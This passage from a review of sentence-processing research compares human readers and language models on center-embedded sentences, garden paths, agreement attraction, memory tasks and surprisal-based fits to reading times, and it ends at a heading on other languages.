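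Pañeda and Lago also measured working memory by asking people to remember letters while they checked arithmetic. People with higher scores were no less prone to the illusion. This is only modest evidence against a memory explanation, because a limit that everyone shares need not produce differences between individuals. The task may also be a poor measure of how easily people confuse similar nouns.

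The statistical explanation does not easily explain why the illusion is strongest when the middle verb is missing, since leaving out any one of the three verbs gives a sentence with two. The table shows the average comprehensibility ratings from Frank and Ernst's first two experiments, in which people rated sentences in their native language.

| Sentence | English | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.45 | 4.04 |
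| Missing the first verb | 3.37 | 3.56 |
| Missing the middle verb | 3.99 | 3.39 |
| Missing the last verb | 3.16 | 2.98 |

In English, only the sentences without the middle verb got significantly higher ratings than the complete ones. Memory can explain this, because people remember the first and last items in a list better than those in between. They are therefore most likely to forget the middle noun, and least likely to notice that its verb is missing. Frank and Ernst favor a combined explanation, in which memory determines which missing verb readers overlook and language statistics determine how surprising the third verb is.

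### Reconstructing what memory has lost

Lossy-context surprisal makes the combination precise, because the reader fills the gaps in an imperfect memory with what is likely in their language. In the notation of Hahn and colleagues, the surprisal of a word w is:

surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | c′) = −log₂ Σ P(w | c) P(c | c′)

Here c′ is what the reader remembers, and the sum runs over every context c the reader might have seen. P(c | c′) is the probability that c was the real context given that memory, and P(w | c) is the probability of word w after c. By Bayes' rule, P(c | c′) is higher for contexts that are common in the language and likely to be remembered as c′.

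For example, a reader might misremember "the maid who the service had sent" as "the maid from the service had sent". The apartment sentence would then have one embedded clause and need only two verbs. Because single embedding is far more common than double embedding, the misremembered version can seem more likely than the original.

An invented example shows how memory and statistics interact. Suppose that a reader who remembers the whole context gives the last verb a probability of 0.9. In language A, a reader who has to reconstruct the context gives it a probability of 0.1, because the likeliest reconstructions don't need another verb. In language B, where clauses often end in verbs, the reader gives it 0.5. If memory fails half the time and readers can't tell when it has failed, the probabilities average out as follows:

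- **Language A:** 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, a surprisal of 1 bit
- **Language B:** 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, a surprisal of about 0.5 bits

The table shows what happens if memory fails more or less often.

| How often memory fails | Surprisal in language A | Surprisal in language B |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.15 bits | 0.15 bits |
| Half the time | 1.00 bits | 0.51 bits |
| Always | 3.32 bits | 1.00 bits |

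The missing-verb illusion occurs when the third verb of a complete sentence becomes more surprising than the second and final verb of the ungrammatical version. Readers with perfect memory would find both languages equally difficult despite their different statistics, but readers who forget at the same rate have twice as much difficulty in one language as in the other.

Memory and statistics are therefore compatible explanations. A Dutch speaker can have the same memory in both languages and still get the illusion only in English, because the same memory loss leads to a different reconstruction in each language. Futrell and Levy, in *Noisy-context surprisal as a human sentence processing cost model* (2017), had already used an early version of this theory to model the difference between English and German, and Futrell and colleagues later gave that difference as one of the main reasons to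 adopt the theory. *Noisy memory encoding explains negative polarity illusions* (2026) calls the theory the best current explanation of the missing-verb illusion, and uses imperfect memory to explain why readers sometimes accept a word such as "ever" without the negation it needs.

### Which words do readers forget?

The theory predicts little until researchers specify what memory loses. Hahn and colleagues assume that people use limited memory as efficiently as possible, which they call resource rationality. In their model, each of the last 20 words stays in memory with a probability that depends on the word and on how many words have followed it. A program adjusted these probabilities to make upcoming words in Wikipedia as predictable as possible while limiting the average number of words retained. The model's knowledge of English came from GPT-2.

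The best strategy was to keep recent words and rarer words. Common words such as "that" and "who" are easier to guess from the rest of the sentence, so the model forgets them more often. But these words also show that one clause is inside another, and losing them can turn a nested sentence into a simpler one.

Unusually, the model predicts that the first noun affects how ready a reader is for the last verb, "was", in a sentence such as "The fact that the doctor who the diplomat mistrusted annoyed the patient was surprising." "That" follows "the fact" about 70 percent of the time but "the report" only about 0.7 percent of the time. A reader who has forgotten "that" should therefore recover it more easily after "fact" than after "report", and should then be more ready for the last verb.

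Hahn and colleagues tested this on 100 English speakers, who built each sentence word by word, choosing between the correct next word and an unsuitable one. In sentences with embedded clauses, people chose the last verb about 166 milliseconds faster when the noun was "fact" than when it was "report". In simple sentences, where the verb came directly after the noun, they were slower to choose the verb after "fact", presumably because they expected "that". Ordinary surprisal predicts the result for simple sentences but not the result for sentences with embedded clauses.

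A second experiment with 200 people gave the same pattern. People also took 96 milliseconds longer on the last verb when the verb before it could plausibly belong to the first noun. A report can annoy a patient but can't cure one, so "annoyed" makes it easier to misremember the sentence as a simpler one about a report.

In a third experiment, people completed openings such as "The report that the doctor who the diplomat…". In English, Spanish and German, they left out a required verb more often after nouns like "report" than after nouns like "fact". People therefore make the missing-verb error when writing as well as reading, and the statistics of the first noun affect how often they make it.

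The model reproduced the human pattern across a wide middle range of memory limits, although the researchers mainly report results for an average of 10 retained words. With about 17 or more, its results were close to those of ordinary surprisal, and with about 4 or fewer, it no longer distinguished between the nested sentences. Simpler kinds of forgetting did worse. When every word was equally likely to be lost, the model did not reproduce the effect of deeper nesting, and when only the most recent words remained, it did not reproduce the advantage of "fact".

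In Frank and colleagues' 2021 study, the illusion appeared only in a measure that includes rereading, which is hard to reconcile with lossy-context surprisal. When readers first passed over the end of the sentence, they often spent longer on it if a verb was missing, as if they had noticed the error. Surprisal usually predicts these first-pass times best, so the illusion should have appeared there if the theory were right. Readers may remember enough to detect the problem at first and become confused only when they try to work out the whole sentence.

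### Related illusions in language models

Hahn and colleagues' comparison also tests whether a transformer picks up human errors from human text. Their model took its statistics of English from GPT-2, but GPT-2's own surprisal, computed with the full context, did not reproduce the advantage of "fact" in nested sentences. The human pattern appeared only when the researchers made the model lose words. Larger versions of GPT-2 made equivalent predictions with the full context, so size alone did not produce the effect. Training GPT-2 to match the distribution of human text was therefore not enough to reproduce this consequence of human forgetting.

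GPT-2 is an early model, and the experiment measured difficulty at the last verb instead of comparing complete sentences with ungrammatical ones. Other early work also suggests that transformers can track nested clauses. *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models* (2019) reports that a transformer and two LSTMs predicted the verbs of center-embedded sentences in the correct order.

Models do reproduce some other illusions. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (2023) tested four models on three of them, with mixed results. One was the comparative illusion, as in "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds acceptable but has no coherent meaning. Only BERT and RoBERTa showed a human-like effect for this illusion, and only on a measure of the whole sentence.

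*When Context Misleads* (2026) found a more consistent effect in models of Dutch. The test used short texts in which "again" did not fit what had happened before. The models gave lower surprisal to the critical word if something else in the text misleadingly matched it, and people make a similar mistake. This might be interference, in which the model treats the misleading match as the relevant event. But a word is also generally more likely after related words, so the statistics of the training text could produce the same effect.

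Researchers could run a sharper test by looking for the missing-verb illusion in matched English and Dutch sentences. A transformer that made full use of the earlier nouns should expect the last verb in both languages. If it showed the illusion only in English, researchers could again vary how similar the nouns are, this time to find out whether the illusion comes from interference or from the model's reliance on how rarely three verbs occur together.

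## Do models fail on the sentences that overload human memory?

Researchers can also test understanding directly by asking who did what in a difficult sentence. Most people answer incorrectly after reading a doubly nested sentence once, but the best models of 2025 answered almost perfectly. Models did worse when the nesting was deeper, when the sentence described something implausible, and when its opening words suggested the wrong structure. Many of these errors disappeared when the models reasoned step by step or saw a few examples first, so forgetting probably didn't cause them.

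### Seven difficult structures

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, gave people and 31 models 538 sentences, each followed by a question. Half the sentences had one of seven difficult structures, and the other half were easier versions. The difficult structures included double center embedding and one designed to cause interference between two similar nouns, such as "banker" and "barber".

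Four of the structures were garden paths, which readers at first misread. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the deer seems to be what the man hunted until "ran" shows that it is the subject of a new clause. The last structure, the depth charge, combines several negations. "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" literally means that we may ignore every head injury, but people usually take it to mean that we should ignore none.

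The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the difficult sentences. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 reason before they answer. The researchers could not turn this off, so they compared low and high reasoning effort.

| Example | People | o4-mini, low effort | GPT-5, low effort | GPT-5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | 13.3 | 28 | 32 | 87 |
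| The complex houses married soldiers. | 18.5 | 52 | 45 | 81 |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | 28.0 | 57 | 83 | 82 |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. | 29.7 | 56 | 45 | 92 |
| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | 32.3 | 69 | 98 | 98 |
| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. | 36.9 | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. | 41.7 | 82 | 65 | 94 |

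At low effort, GPT-5 had almost no trouble with nesting or similar nouns. On the four garden paths it averaged 46.8 percent, compared with 25.8 percent for people.

The garden-path scores exaggerate how often readers misunderstood the structure. After the sentence about the deer, the question was "Did the man hunt the deer?" and the expected answer was no. The sentence doesn't say what the man hunted, but the deer is a reasonable guess. When the researchers removed the ambiguity by writing "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", people still gave the expected answer only 19.1 percent of the time, and GPT-5 did so 27 percent of the time. This question mostly measures whether readers guess that the man hunted the deer.

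The sentence about the chef is a better test. Garden paths misled GPT-5 at low effort. It scored 65 percent on sentences like the one about the chef and 98 percent on versions that made the structure clear, such as "The chef which was hired last month worked overtime." For sentences like the one about the houses, the scores were 45 and 80 percent.

High reasoning effort raised GPT-5's scores on the four garden paths by 29 to 55 points, to an average of about 88 percent. It could not help with nesting or similar nouns, where the model was already close to perfect. Reasoning helped some weaker models with these structures. Qwen-32B gained 19 points on double center embedding and 13 on interference from similar nouns, but the smallest Qwen model lost 27 and 46 points, respectively.

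### Keeping the wrong analysis

Amouyal and colleagues suggest that garden-path sentences are hard for models because the reader has to discard an interpretation, whereas nesting and interference mainly require a large working memory. They leave this idea for others to test.

Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, provides some evidence from 24 models with up to 70 billion parameters that a misreading can affect how models process the next sentence. After a garden-path sentence about a man and a deer, the models were given a new opening such as "While the nurse washed the baby". They were more likely to treat the baby as the object of "washed" than after control sentences. The effect was about three-quarters as strong as after a sentence in which the deer really was the object. People showed a similar effect in an earlier experiment that Ding describes. They completed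 such openings with an object 33.6 percent of the time after a garden-path sentence and 29.1 percent after a version with a comma.

A transformer computes its representation of "the deer" before it reaches "ran" and does not change it afterward. Later words can carry the correction, but the original analysis remains available. When Ding replaced the stored representations of "the deer" in the two largest models tested this way, almost all of the effect disappeared, which indicates that the effect comes from keeping the original analysis rather than from forgetting. Ding measured the influence on later sentences, not answers to questions, so it is plausible but unproven that the retained analysis also causes the errors Amouyal and colleagues found.

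### Similar rankings with different scores

Models and people can find the same structures hardest even if their scores are far apart. Amouyal and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the scores and compares only their order. For seven structures with no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (7 × (7² − 1)) = 1 − Σd²/56

Here d is the difference between a structure's rank for people and its rank for the model. The rankings for people and o4-mini differ by one place for four structures and agree on the other three. The sum of d² is therefore 4, and the correlation is 0.93, the highest for any model. Yet o4-mini answered 99 percent of the interference questions correctly, compared with 37 percent for people.

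A high correlation is weak evidence of a shared memory limit. Some of the agreement comes from questions like the one about the deer, which are hard for reasons unrelated to memory. The human ranking is also uncertain. Depth charges and sentences like the one about the policeman differ by only 1.7 points, with about 400 answers for each.

Comparing each difficult sentence with its easier version is more informative. Llama-1B scored 33 percent on double center embedding and 83 percent on the easier versions, Qwen-4B scored 55 and 89 percent, and GPT-5 scored 98 and 95 percent. Nesting therefore hurt two of these transformers badly but did not hurt GPT-5, which would be surprising if the difficulty came from a memory limit built into the architecture.

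### Unequal conditions

The people in this study saw one word at a time, each for 400 milliseconds followed by a 100-millisecond blank. The 11-word sentence about the man, the teacher and the student was therefore gone after 5.5 seconds. The question then appeared for five seconds, and the researchers counted late answers as wrong.

People therefore had to remember the sentence, while the models still had every word in their input when they answered. This is a fair test of what people understand from a single quick reading, but not of what they can work out. The scores would probably be closer if people could reread the sentence.

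The question about double center embedding was also easier than it looks, because it was always about the innermost clause. A reader can answer "Who did the student like?" from the consecutive words "the teacher that the student liked", without connecting "the man" to "sat" at the other end of the sentence.

### Deeper nesting with examples

Hardt (2025), in *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs*, gave GPT-4 sentences such as "The teacher the student the driver hit saw is happy", with up to four embedded clauses. Some questions were about the innermost clause ("Who hit who?") and others were about the next one out ("Who saw who?"). The prompt contained either no solved examples or several with the same depth of nesting. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

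| Question about | Examples in the prompt | Two embedded clauses | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innermost clause | 0 | 50.0 | 38.5 | 19.5 |
| Innermost clause | 5 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 84.5 |
| Next clause out | 0 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Next clause out | 5 | 90.5 | 98.0 | 41.0 |
| Next clause out | 25 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 84.0 |

Without examples, GPT-4 failed almost completely on the next clause out. With 25 examples, it was nearly perfect for up to three embedded clauses. In Hardt's informal survey of nine people, accuracy was 61 percent with two embedded clauses and 53 percent with three.

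The examples made the input longer, so they can't have helped by reducing the load on memory. Hardt argues that they clarified the task and let the model use what it already knew about grammar. But because the examples always had the same depth as the test sentence, GPT-4 could instead have learned where in the sentence the answer would be. Hardt made it harder to count words by sometimes adding an adjective to a noun. With 15 of these examples, accuracy on the next clause out was 95 percent with two embedded clauses, 100 percent with three and 63.5 percent with four. This makes it unlikely that the model was counting words, but counting nouns would still work.

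### A fairer comparison of people and models

In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, Lampinen (2024) used examples that were easier than the test, which was to choose a singular or plural verb in a nested sentence. Yair Lakretz and colleagues had found that transformers did worse than guessing in the hardest condition, where a singular noun stands between two plural ones. For example, "The doctors that the cyclist near the trees…" needs "visits", not "visit".

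Lampinen pointed out that the people in that research had completed 40 training trials and received feedback throughout, while the models got no instructions or examples. Lampinen therefore gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, a few correct sentences before each test. Without a prompt, Chinchilla did worse than chance in two conditions. With two short sentences, it made fewer errors than people in every condition, and with eight, its error rate was below 10 percent in all of them. A model one-tenth the size also outperformed people.

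Copying a pattern from the prompt can't explain these results, because Chinchilla still did much better than people in the hardest condition when none of the prompt's eight sentences contained a nested clause. The prompt may only have signaled that the text would be grammatical, which is not always true of the internet text that models are trained on.

Lampinen also reanalyzed the human data. People were not clearly better than chance when they first saw the hardest sentences after their training. They may have improved with practice, but with only 55 people and five such sentences each, the trend was not statistically significant. The comparison with models is also imperfect because the people read Italian and looked for errors, while the models read English and chose the next word.

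Chinchilla's remaining errors depended more on structure than on distance. Adding two plural phrases just before the verb raised the error rate modestly, and adding another level of nesting raised it more. If the model were losing earlier words as the distance grew, the extra phrases should have caused more errors.

*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) attributes this kind of success to models' perfect access to large amounts of context, whereas people must filter and suppress information. But access alone is not enough, because Chinchilla failed without a prompt even though it had the same access to the test sentence.

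### Plausible and implausible sentences

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) gives a less favorable picture of what models understand. Its test, CenterBench, has 9,720 questions about sentences with one to six embedded clauses. Half the sentences are plausible, such as "The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over." The other half pair nouns with unsuitable verbs, so that a train pedals and an airplane whistles.

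The researchers tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with a reasoning counterpart. Without reasoning, average accuracy fell from about 80 percent with one embedded clause to between 24 and 52 percent with six. Plausibility made little difference with one or two embedded clauses, but with six the models scored over nine points higher on plausible sentences.

These averages include some confusing questions, such as "What is the consequence of the dog's involvement?", for which the expected answer can be "none". The table shows Claude's accuracy on the simplest questions, like "What did the dog do?", which are easier to interpret.

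| Embedded clauses | Plausible | Implausible | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 88.4% | 81.8% | 99.5% | 93.4% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| 4 | 87.0% | 53.0% | 97.4% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83.9% | 51.0% | 99.5% | 93.1% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

Without reasoning, Claude correctly answered four-fifths of the questions about the deepest plausible sentences, but fewer than half of those about implausible ones. Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that models rely increasingly on familiar meanings instead of grammatical analysis. The results fit this conclusion better than memory loss, since a model that lost the words would struggle to recover them by reasoning. In its reasoning texts, Gemini sometimes chose the verb that made more sense over the one the grammar required, which also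 supports the conclusion.

Interference is another possible explanation, because the researchers made the implausible sentences by swapping verbs between nouns in the same sentence. In "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail", the waiter delivered the mail, but the mailman is a tempting wrong answer. A model that makes this error could be relying on familiar meanings or retrieving the wrong noun from several candidates. Researchers could separate these explanations by using verbs that are unusual for every noun in the sentence, so that no noun is a tempting answer.

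We can't tell from this study whether people make the same errors. Only 24 people took part, three for each combination of depth and plausibility. Their accuracy on plausible sentences fell from 83 to 39 percent by the third level and then rose to 72 percent at the fourth, probably by chance.

GPT-5 is the newest model in any of these comprehension tests. Later models are generally more capable, so current systems may score higher. The 2026 studies by Ding and others used smaller open models, whose internals researchers can examine.

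### Agreement attraction

Agreement attraction points more specifically to human memory. People read the incorrect verb "were" faster in "The key to the cabinets were rusty" than in "The key to the cabinet were rusty." The usual explanation is interference from "cabinets", the only plural noun. People reliably show the effect only when the subject is singular and the sentence is ungrammatical.

von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, looked for this whole pattern in 11 transformers with up to 4 billion parameters. In sentences like the one about the key, all the models matched the main human effect. A plural distractor lowered the surprisal of the wrong verb by an average of 2.4 bits. Most models also showed a much smaller effect with plural subjects, which the human reading experiment did not find.

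The models no longer resembled people on object relative clauses, such as "the marines that the officer were training", where the distracting noun "marines" comes before the subject. People show the same pattern here as before, but the models differed widely from one another, and none reproduced it.

If the models searched for a subject the way people are thought to, they should show attraction in both constructions. They may instead show it in "The key to the cabinets" because they learned from agreement errors in the training text, which could be more common in that construction. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) also found signs, from errors at different stages of training, that models rely on specific patterns for agreement instead of one general rule. However, von der Malsburg and Padó used fairly small models without prompts, and Lampinen's results show how much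 a prompt can change a model's agreement.

### Direct tests of memory

A model can fail a memory test with random letters because it misunderstands the task. An early study gave the N-back task to GPT-3.5 and concluded that the model had a human-like capacity of about three items. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) challenged this conclusion, finding that weak models' errors fit a different version of the task, such as comparing each letter with the previous one instead of the one three places back. GPT-3.5 tended to start with the right task and drift to another as its errors accumulated.

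Gong checked whether 15 models had misunderstood the task, showing them the correct earlier answers so that errors could not accumulate. The models' answers fit a different version of the task better than the assigned one in only 14 of 90 cases, all involving small models and distances of at least four letters. Performance still declined with distance, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the decline. Even the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, fell from a d′ of 4.28 at a distance of one letter to 1.15 at six.

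The models usually attended to the right letter even when they made an error. When they missed a true match two letters back, the attention heads most important for the task had attended to other letters only 16 percent of the time.

Gong also trained tiny transformers on this task alone. With two layers, they performed almost equally well at every distance from one to six. The architecture therefore does not make the limit in large language models inevitable. The limit presumably depends on what they learned from ordinary text, which rarely requires comparing letters at exact distances.

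*Unable to Forget* (2025) studied interference from outdated information. Its test repeatedly changes the values attached to labels and then asks the model for some of them. Each doubling of the number of changes lowered accuracy by about the same number of points. More changes also make the input longer, so the researchers ran another test that kept the length fixed and varied how many labels the model had to report. They concluded that interference limits accuracy independently of length.

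A memory limit of this kind doesn't necessarily stop a model from understanding nested sentences. GPT-5 answered every question about the banker and the barber correctly at low effort, perhaps because nouns in a sentence are easier to tell apart by grammar and meaning than random letters are by position alone.

### Would more time or memory change a model's answers?

Ziv and colleagues argue that a model's competence is not separate from its performance, because more time or memory would not change its answers. By contrast, a person who can't follow a nested sentence at first can often work it out with a pencil and enough time.

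Reasoning gives a model something similar, since it can write down intermediate results and use them later. With reasoning, the same Claude model's accuracy on the deepest implausible sentences rose from 43 to 92 percent. Its accuracy stayed between 91.9 and 93.4 percent with two to six embedded clauses, so reasoning almost removed the effect of depth. We would expect this from a system that has a general rule for nesting but can't always apply it in one step. The claim that more time makes no difference is therefore wrong for current models.

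Extra load can also change a model's answers. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, mixed arithmetic problems into sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender." GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini misread implausible sentences more often when they had to solve the problems than when they could ignore them, although o3-mini and o4-mini still scored close to 100 percent. The other four models did about equally badly in both cases, so for them the interruptions may have mattered more than the extra work. The 14 people in the analysis also relied more on plausibility under load, but they were too few for a statistical test.

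None of this proves that models have the same kind of grammatical competence as people. A reasoning model might use a different method, such as listing the nouns and verbs and pairing them from the inside out, which it could have learned from explanations of these sentences. Reasoning also lowered Claude's accuracy on medium-difficulty questions about implausible sentences with one embedded clause, from 95.0 to 82.5 percent, and the reasoning texts contain a correct count of the nouns followed by doubts about it.

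Lampinen mentions a more general criticism, that claims about competence are essentially unfalsifiable because any failure can be blamed on performance. Researchers can make such claims testable for models by predicting which change will remove which errors. If the errors come from misinterpreting the task, for instance, a few easy examples should remove them.

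## Why do better language models predict human reading times less well?

Comprehension questions show what people understood but not which word gave them trouble, so researchers measure how long people spend on each word and compare those times with a language model's surprisal. In early studies, the models that predicted text best also fit reading times best. Among larger transformers the relationship reversed, and in most of the English data the models that predict text best now fit reading times worst.

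The usual explanation is that large models assign high probability to words that surprise most readers. They may do so because they have learned more facts and phrases than any person could, or because they retain the earlier text more accurately. Only the second would be a difference in working memory, and there is less evidence for it.

### How researchers test surprisal theory

Surprisal theory holds that reading time rises in proportion to surprisal, and *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2026) describes two reasons why it should. John Hale, who proposed the theory in 2001, showed that a word's surprisal measures how much of the probability of the possible sentence structures the word rules out. Roger Levy later showed that it also measures how far the word changes a reader's beliefs about the structure.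 If a reader gives structure A a probability of 0.75 and structure B 0.25, a word that is impossible under A and certain under B has a surprisal of −log₂ 0.25, or 2 bits.

Long words and rare words take more time to read in any context, so researchers have to separate their effect from that of surprisal. They fit two regressions to the same reading times. In their simplest form these are:

baseline: time = β₀ + β₁ × length + β₂ × log frequency + error

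full: time = β₀ + β₁ × length + β₂ × log frequency + β₃ × surprisal + error

Researchers estimate the coefficients separately for each regression. Most studies also include the properties of the preceding word or two, to allow for delayed effects. Each regression then assigns a probability density to every observed reading time, and the gain in log-likelihood is the average difference over all N words:

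Δ = (1/N) × Σ [log p_full(time) − log p_baseline(time)]

This gain is the usual measure of psychometric fit. *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) calculated it for languages from five families, including Korean, Turkish, Hebrew and Finnish. Between 29 and 54 people per language had read translations of the same 12 encyclopedia-style articles while a camera tracked their eyes. The main measure was gaze duration, the time people spend on a word before their eyes first leave it.

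Surprisal from a multilingual transformer improved predictions of reading time in all 11 languages, with gains between 0.012 and 0.040 per word. If the errors follow a normal distribution, surprisal accounted for roughly 2 to 8 percent of the variation that word length and frequency left unexplained. Each extra bit of surprisal added 2 to 4 milliseconds to the word's own reading time. A straight line described the relationship as well as a curve did, as surprisal theory predicts.

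### What a gain in fit shows

A positive gain means that surprisal carries information about reading times that the baseline lacks, but readers may still form their expectations differently from the model. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) compared small transformers that psychologists often use and found that the output word probabilities of GPT-2 and Pythia-160M correlated at 0.92. But converting each layer's internal state into word probabilities showed that the probabilities of likely words rose gradually through Pythia's layers and jumped sharply at the end of GPT-2. Some of this contrast may come from how the two networks encode words, because the conversion assumes that every layer uses the same code as the final layer. Even so, many different procedures can produce similar probabilities.

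The gain also doesn't depend on the absolute size of a model's surprisals. If a model gave every word half the surprisal another model gave it, the regression would double β₃ and the gain would be the same. Psychometric fit therefore tests whether a model assigns higher surprisal to the words people read more slowly, not whether it predicts the right number of milliseconds. To test the size of an effect, researchers must first estimate a conversion rate from bits to milliseconds on other sentences.

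### How the relationship reversed

For several years, language models that predicted the next word better also predicted human reading times better. In *Lower Perplexity is Not Always Human-Like*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2021) trained 111 models of English that differed in architecture, amount of training text and length of training. They compared the models' surprisals with the eye movements of ten people reading newspaper editorials. The correlation between perplexity and fit was −0.87, so models that were less uncertain about the next word tended to match the readers better.

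Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite in 17 publicly available transformers with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used the same editorials and the reading times for ten stories that Xu and Futrell also analyzed. In all three families of models, each larger model fit the reading times worse than the one before.

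They then looked for the words responsible for the decline. The larger the model, the more it underestimated reading times for names, other nouns and adjectives. For these words, the largest model's average surprisal was typically more than 2 bits lower than the smallest model's. A large model assigns very low surprisal to "Presley" after "Elvis", but people take longer to read a name than a common noun such as "singer".

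The regression also overestimated the time people spend on some function words when it used the larger models' surprisals. Those surprisals are lower overall, so the regression assigns more milliseconds to each bit. The predicted times are then too long for words such as conjunctions, whose surprisal hardly changes with model size.

Errors on a few of the problem words suggest a role for memory rather than vocabulary. In the stories, as models in one family got larger, they increasingly underestimated reading times at nouns and verbs that complete long dependencies. Words that end a center-embedded phrase also contributed to the decline, but in the editorials the larger models overestimated reading times at these words.

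The early studies had used small models with little training, while the later ones had used large models with a lot of training. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) separated the effects of size and training by using the Pythia models, whose developers saved copies at many points during training. All eight models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, were trained on the same text in the same order. Most fit reading times best after 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. At that point, size made no consistent difference. After the full 300 billion tokens, every increase in size made the fit worse.

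Oh and Schuler also trained some much smaller models. The smallest had too little capacity to fit reading times well, and among these, models that predicted the next word better still fit reading times better. The early and late studies can therefore both be right, because they covered different parts of a curve in which fit rises and then falls as models improve. The exact location of the peak is less certain, because the baseline in this study left out word frequency.

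The best-fitting models had seen two billion tokens of text. Oh and Linzen estimate that an English-speaking child has experienced at most 100 million words by the age of 12. Because the models had seen many times more, their good fit can't come from having had the same amount of experience as a reader. They presumably learn less from each sentence than a person does, and need more text to form the same expectations.

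*The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) finds the decline even in models whose training text excludes the test passages, which rules out prior exposure to those passages as the explanation. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports the same decline for brain scans that track blood flow. However, better models are better at predicting the N400, an electrical brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word. Because the N400 is one of the brain's main responses to words, large models can't have become less human-like in every respect.

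### More knowledge and better memory than a reader

Oh and Linzen attribute the reversal to two kinds of superhuman memory. The first is long-term memory, which is what a model retains from its training text. Someone who reads "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" may not know what comes next, but a large model will predict "Tupelo". Current models train on up to 15 trillion words, can memorize some passages after a handful of exposures, and don't easily forget them. They can also predict the next word in idioms and famous documents whose wording most readers don't know.

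Names provide the most direct evidence, since large models underestimate reading times on them most severely. Oh and Linzen also cite an experiment with texts from specialized fields such as biology and physics. Some extra training in a field helped a model match the reading times of people who knew that field, but too much made the match worse. This would make sense if the model eventually knew more than the experts.

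Oh and Linzen use "short-term memory" to mean access to the earlier words of the current text. The clearest evidence that models have better access to these words than people do comes from passages that repeat. A transformer with enough training assigns the repeated words probabilities close to one because it can copy them from their first appearance. People guessed the repeated words much less accurately, and they sped up less on the second reading than word-for-word memory would allow.

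The other main evidence comes from deeply nested sentences, where Hahn and colleagues had shown that GPT-2 with its full context underestimates how much people slow down at the last verb. Oh and Linzen suggest that the verb's possible subjects interfere little with one another in transformers, perhaps because transformers can retrieve several items at once. That may be true of nouns in a sentence, but Gong's letter task shows that interference can affect transformers.

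Oh and Linzen call the evidence "observational and preliminary", because most of it comes from ordinary text in which nobody varied what readers knew or had to remember. People may find a name hard because they don't know it or because they have forgotten an earlier mention. Longer training doesn't separate these explanations either, since it gives a model more facts and also makes it better at copying from its context. Oh and Linzen propose asking readers what they know about a topic before measuring their reading times, and varying how much text separates two mentions of the same item.

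Larger models seem to predict reading times less well mostly because they know more facts than readers do. Names, nouns and adjectives account for most of the growing error, and a perfect memory of the current page would not give a reader outside facts such as where Elvis was born. The worse fit does show that large models predict text differently from people, but on its own it is weak evidence about working memory.

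### Do reading times reflect only the last few words?

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that ordinary reading times mainly reflect how often a word follows the few words before it. N-gram models use these simple statistics to estimate a word's probability. Transformers learn them early in training and then learn more complex patterns, which improve their predictions of the next word but not of reading times. This explanation requires neither kind of superhuman memory.

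One explanation starts from how fast people read. The eyes usually leave a word within 250 milliseconds, and the brain has to plan the movement before that. At that point, at most about 450 milliseconds have passed since the reader first looked at the previous word. The brain is still activating the previous word's meaning and has not yet combined it with the rest of the sentence. So the decision to move on must often depend on a rough idea of the context.

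The data fit this proposal closely. Word frequency and bigram surprisal correlated with reading times better than statistics over longer sequences did. Michaelov and Levy then compared saved copies of the Pythia models from different points in training. The more a model's surprisals resembled those of bigrams, the better they correlated with the time people spent on a word when they first read it. Across all the copies, the correlation between resemblance to bigrams and fit to reading times was 0.99 for one set of English texts and 0.97 for another.

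These high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because resemblance to n-grams and fit to reading times both rise early in training and then fall, and anything else that peaked at the same time would also correlate with them. The proposal still changes how we should interpret models with weakened memory. If hiding most of the context makes a model fit reading times better, readers may have forgotten that context, or their eyes may have moved on before they could use it.

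### Reading times in other languages

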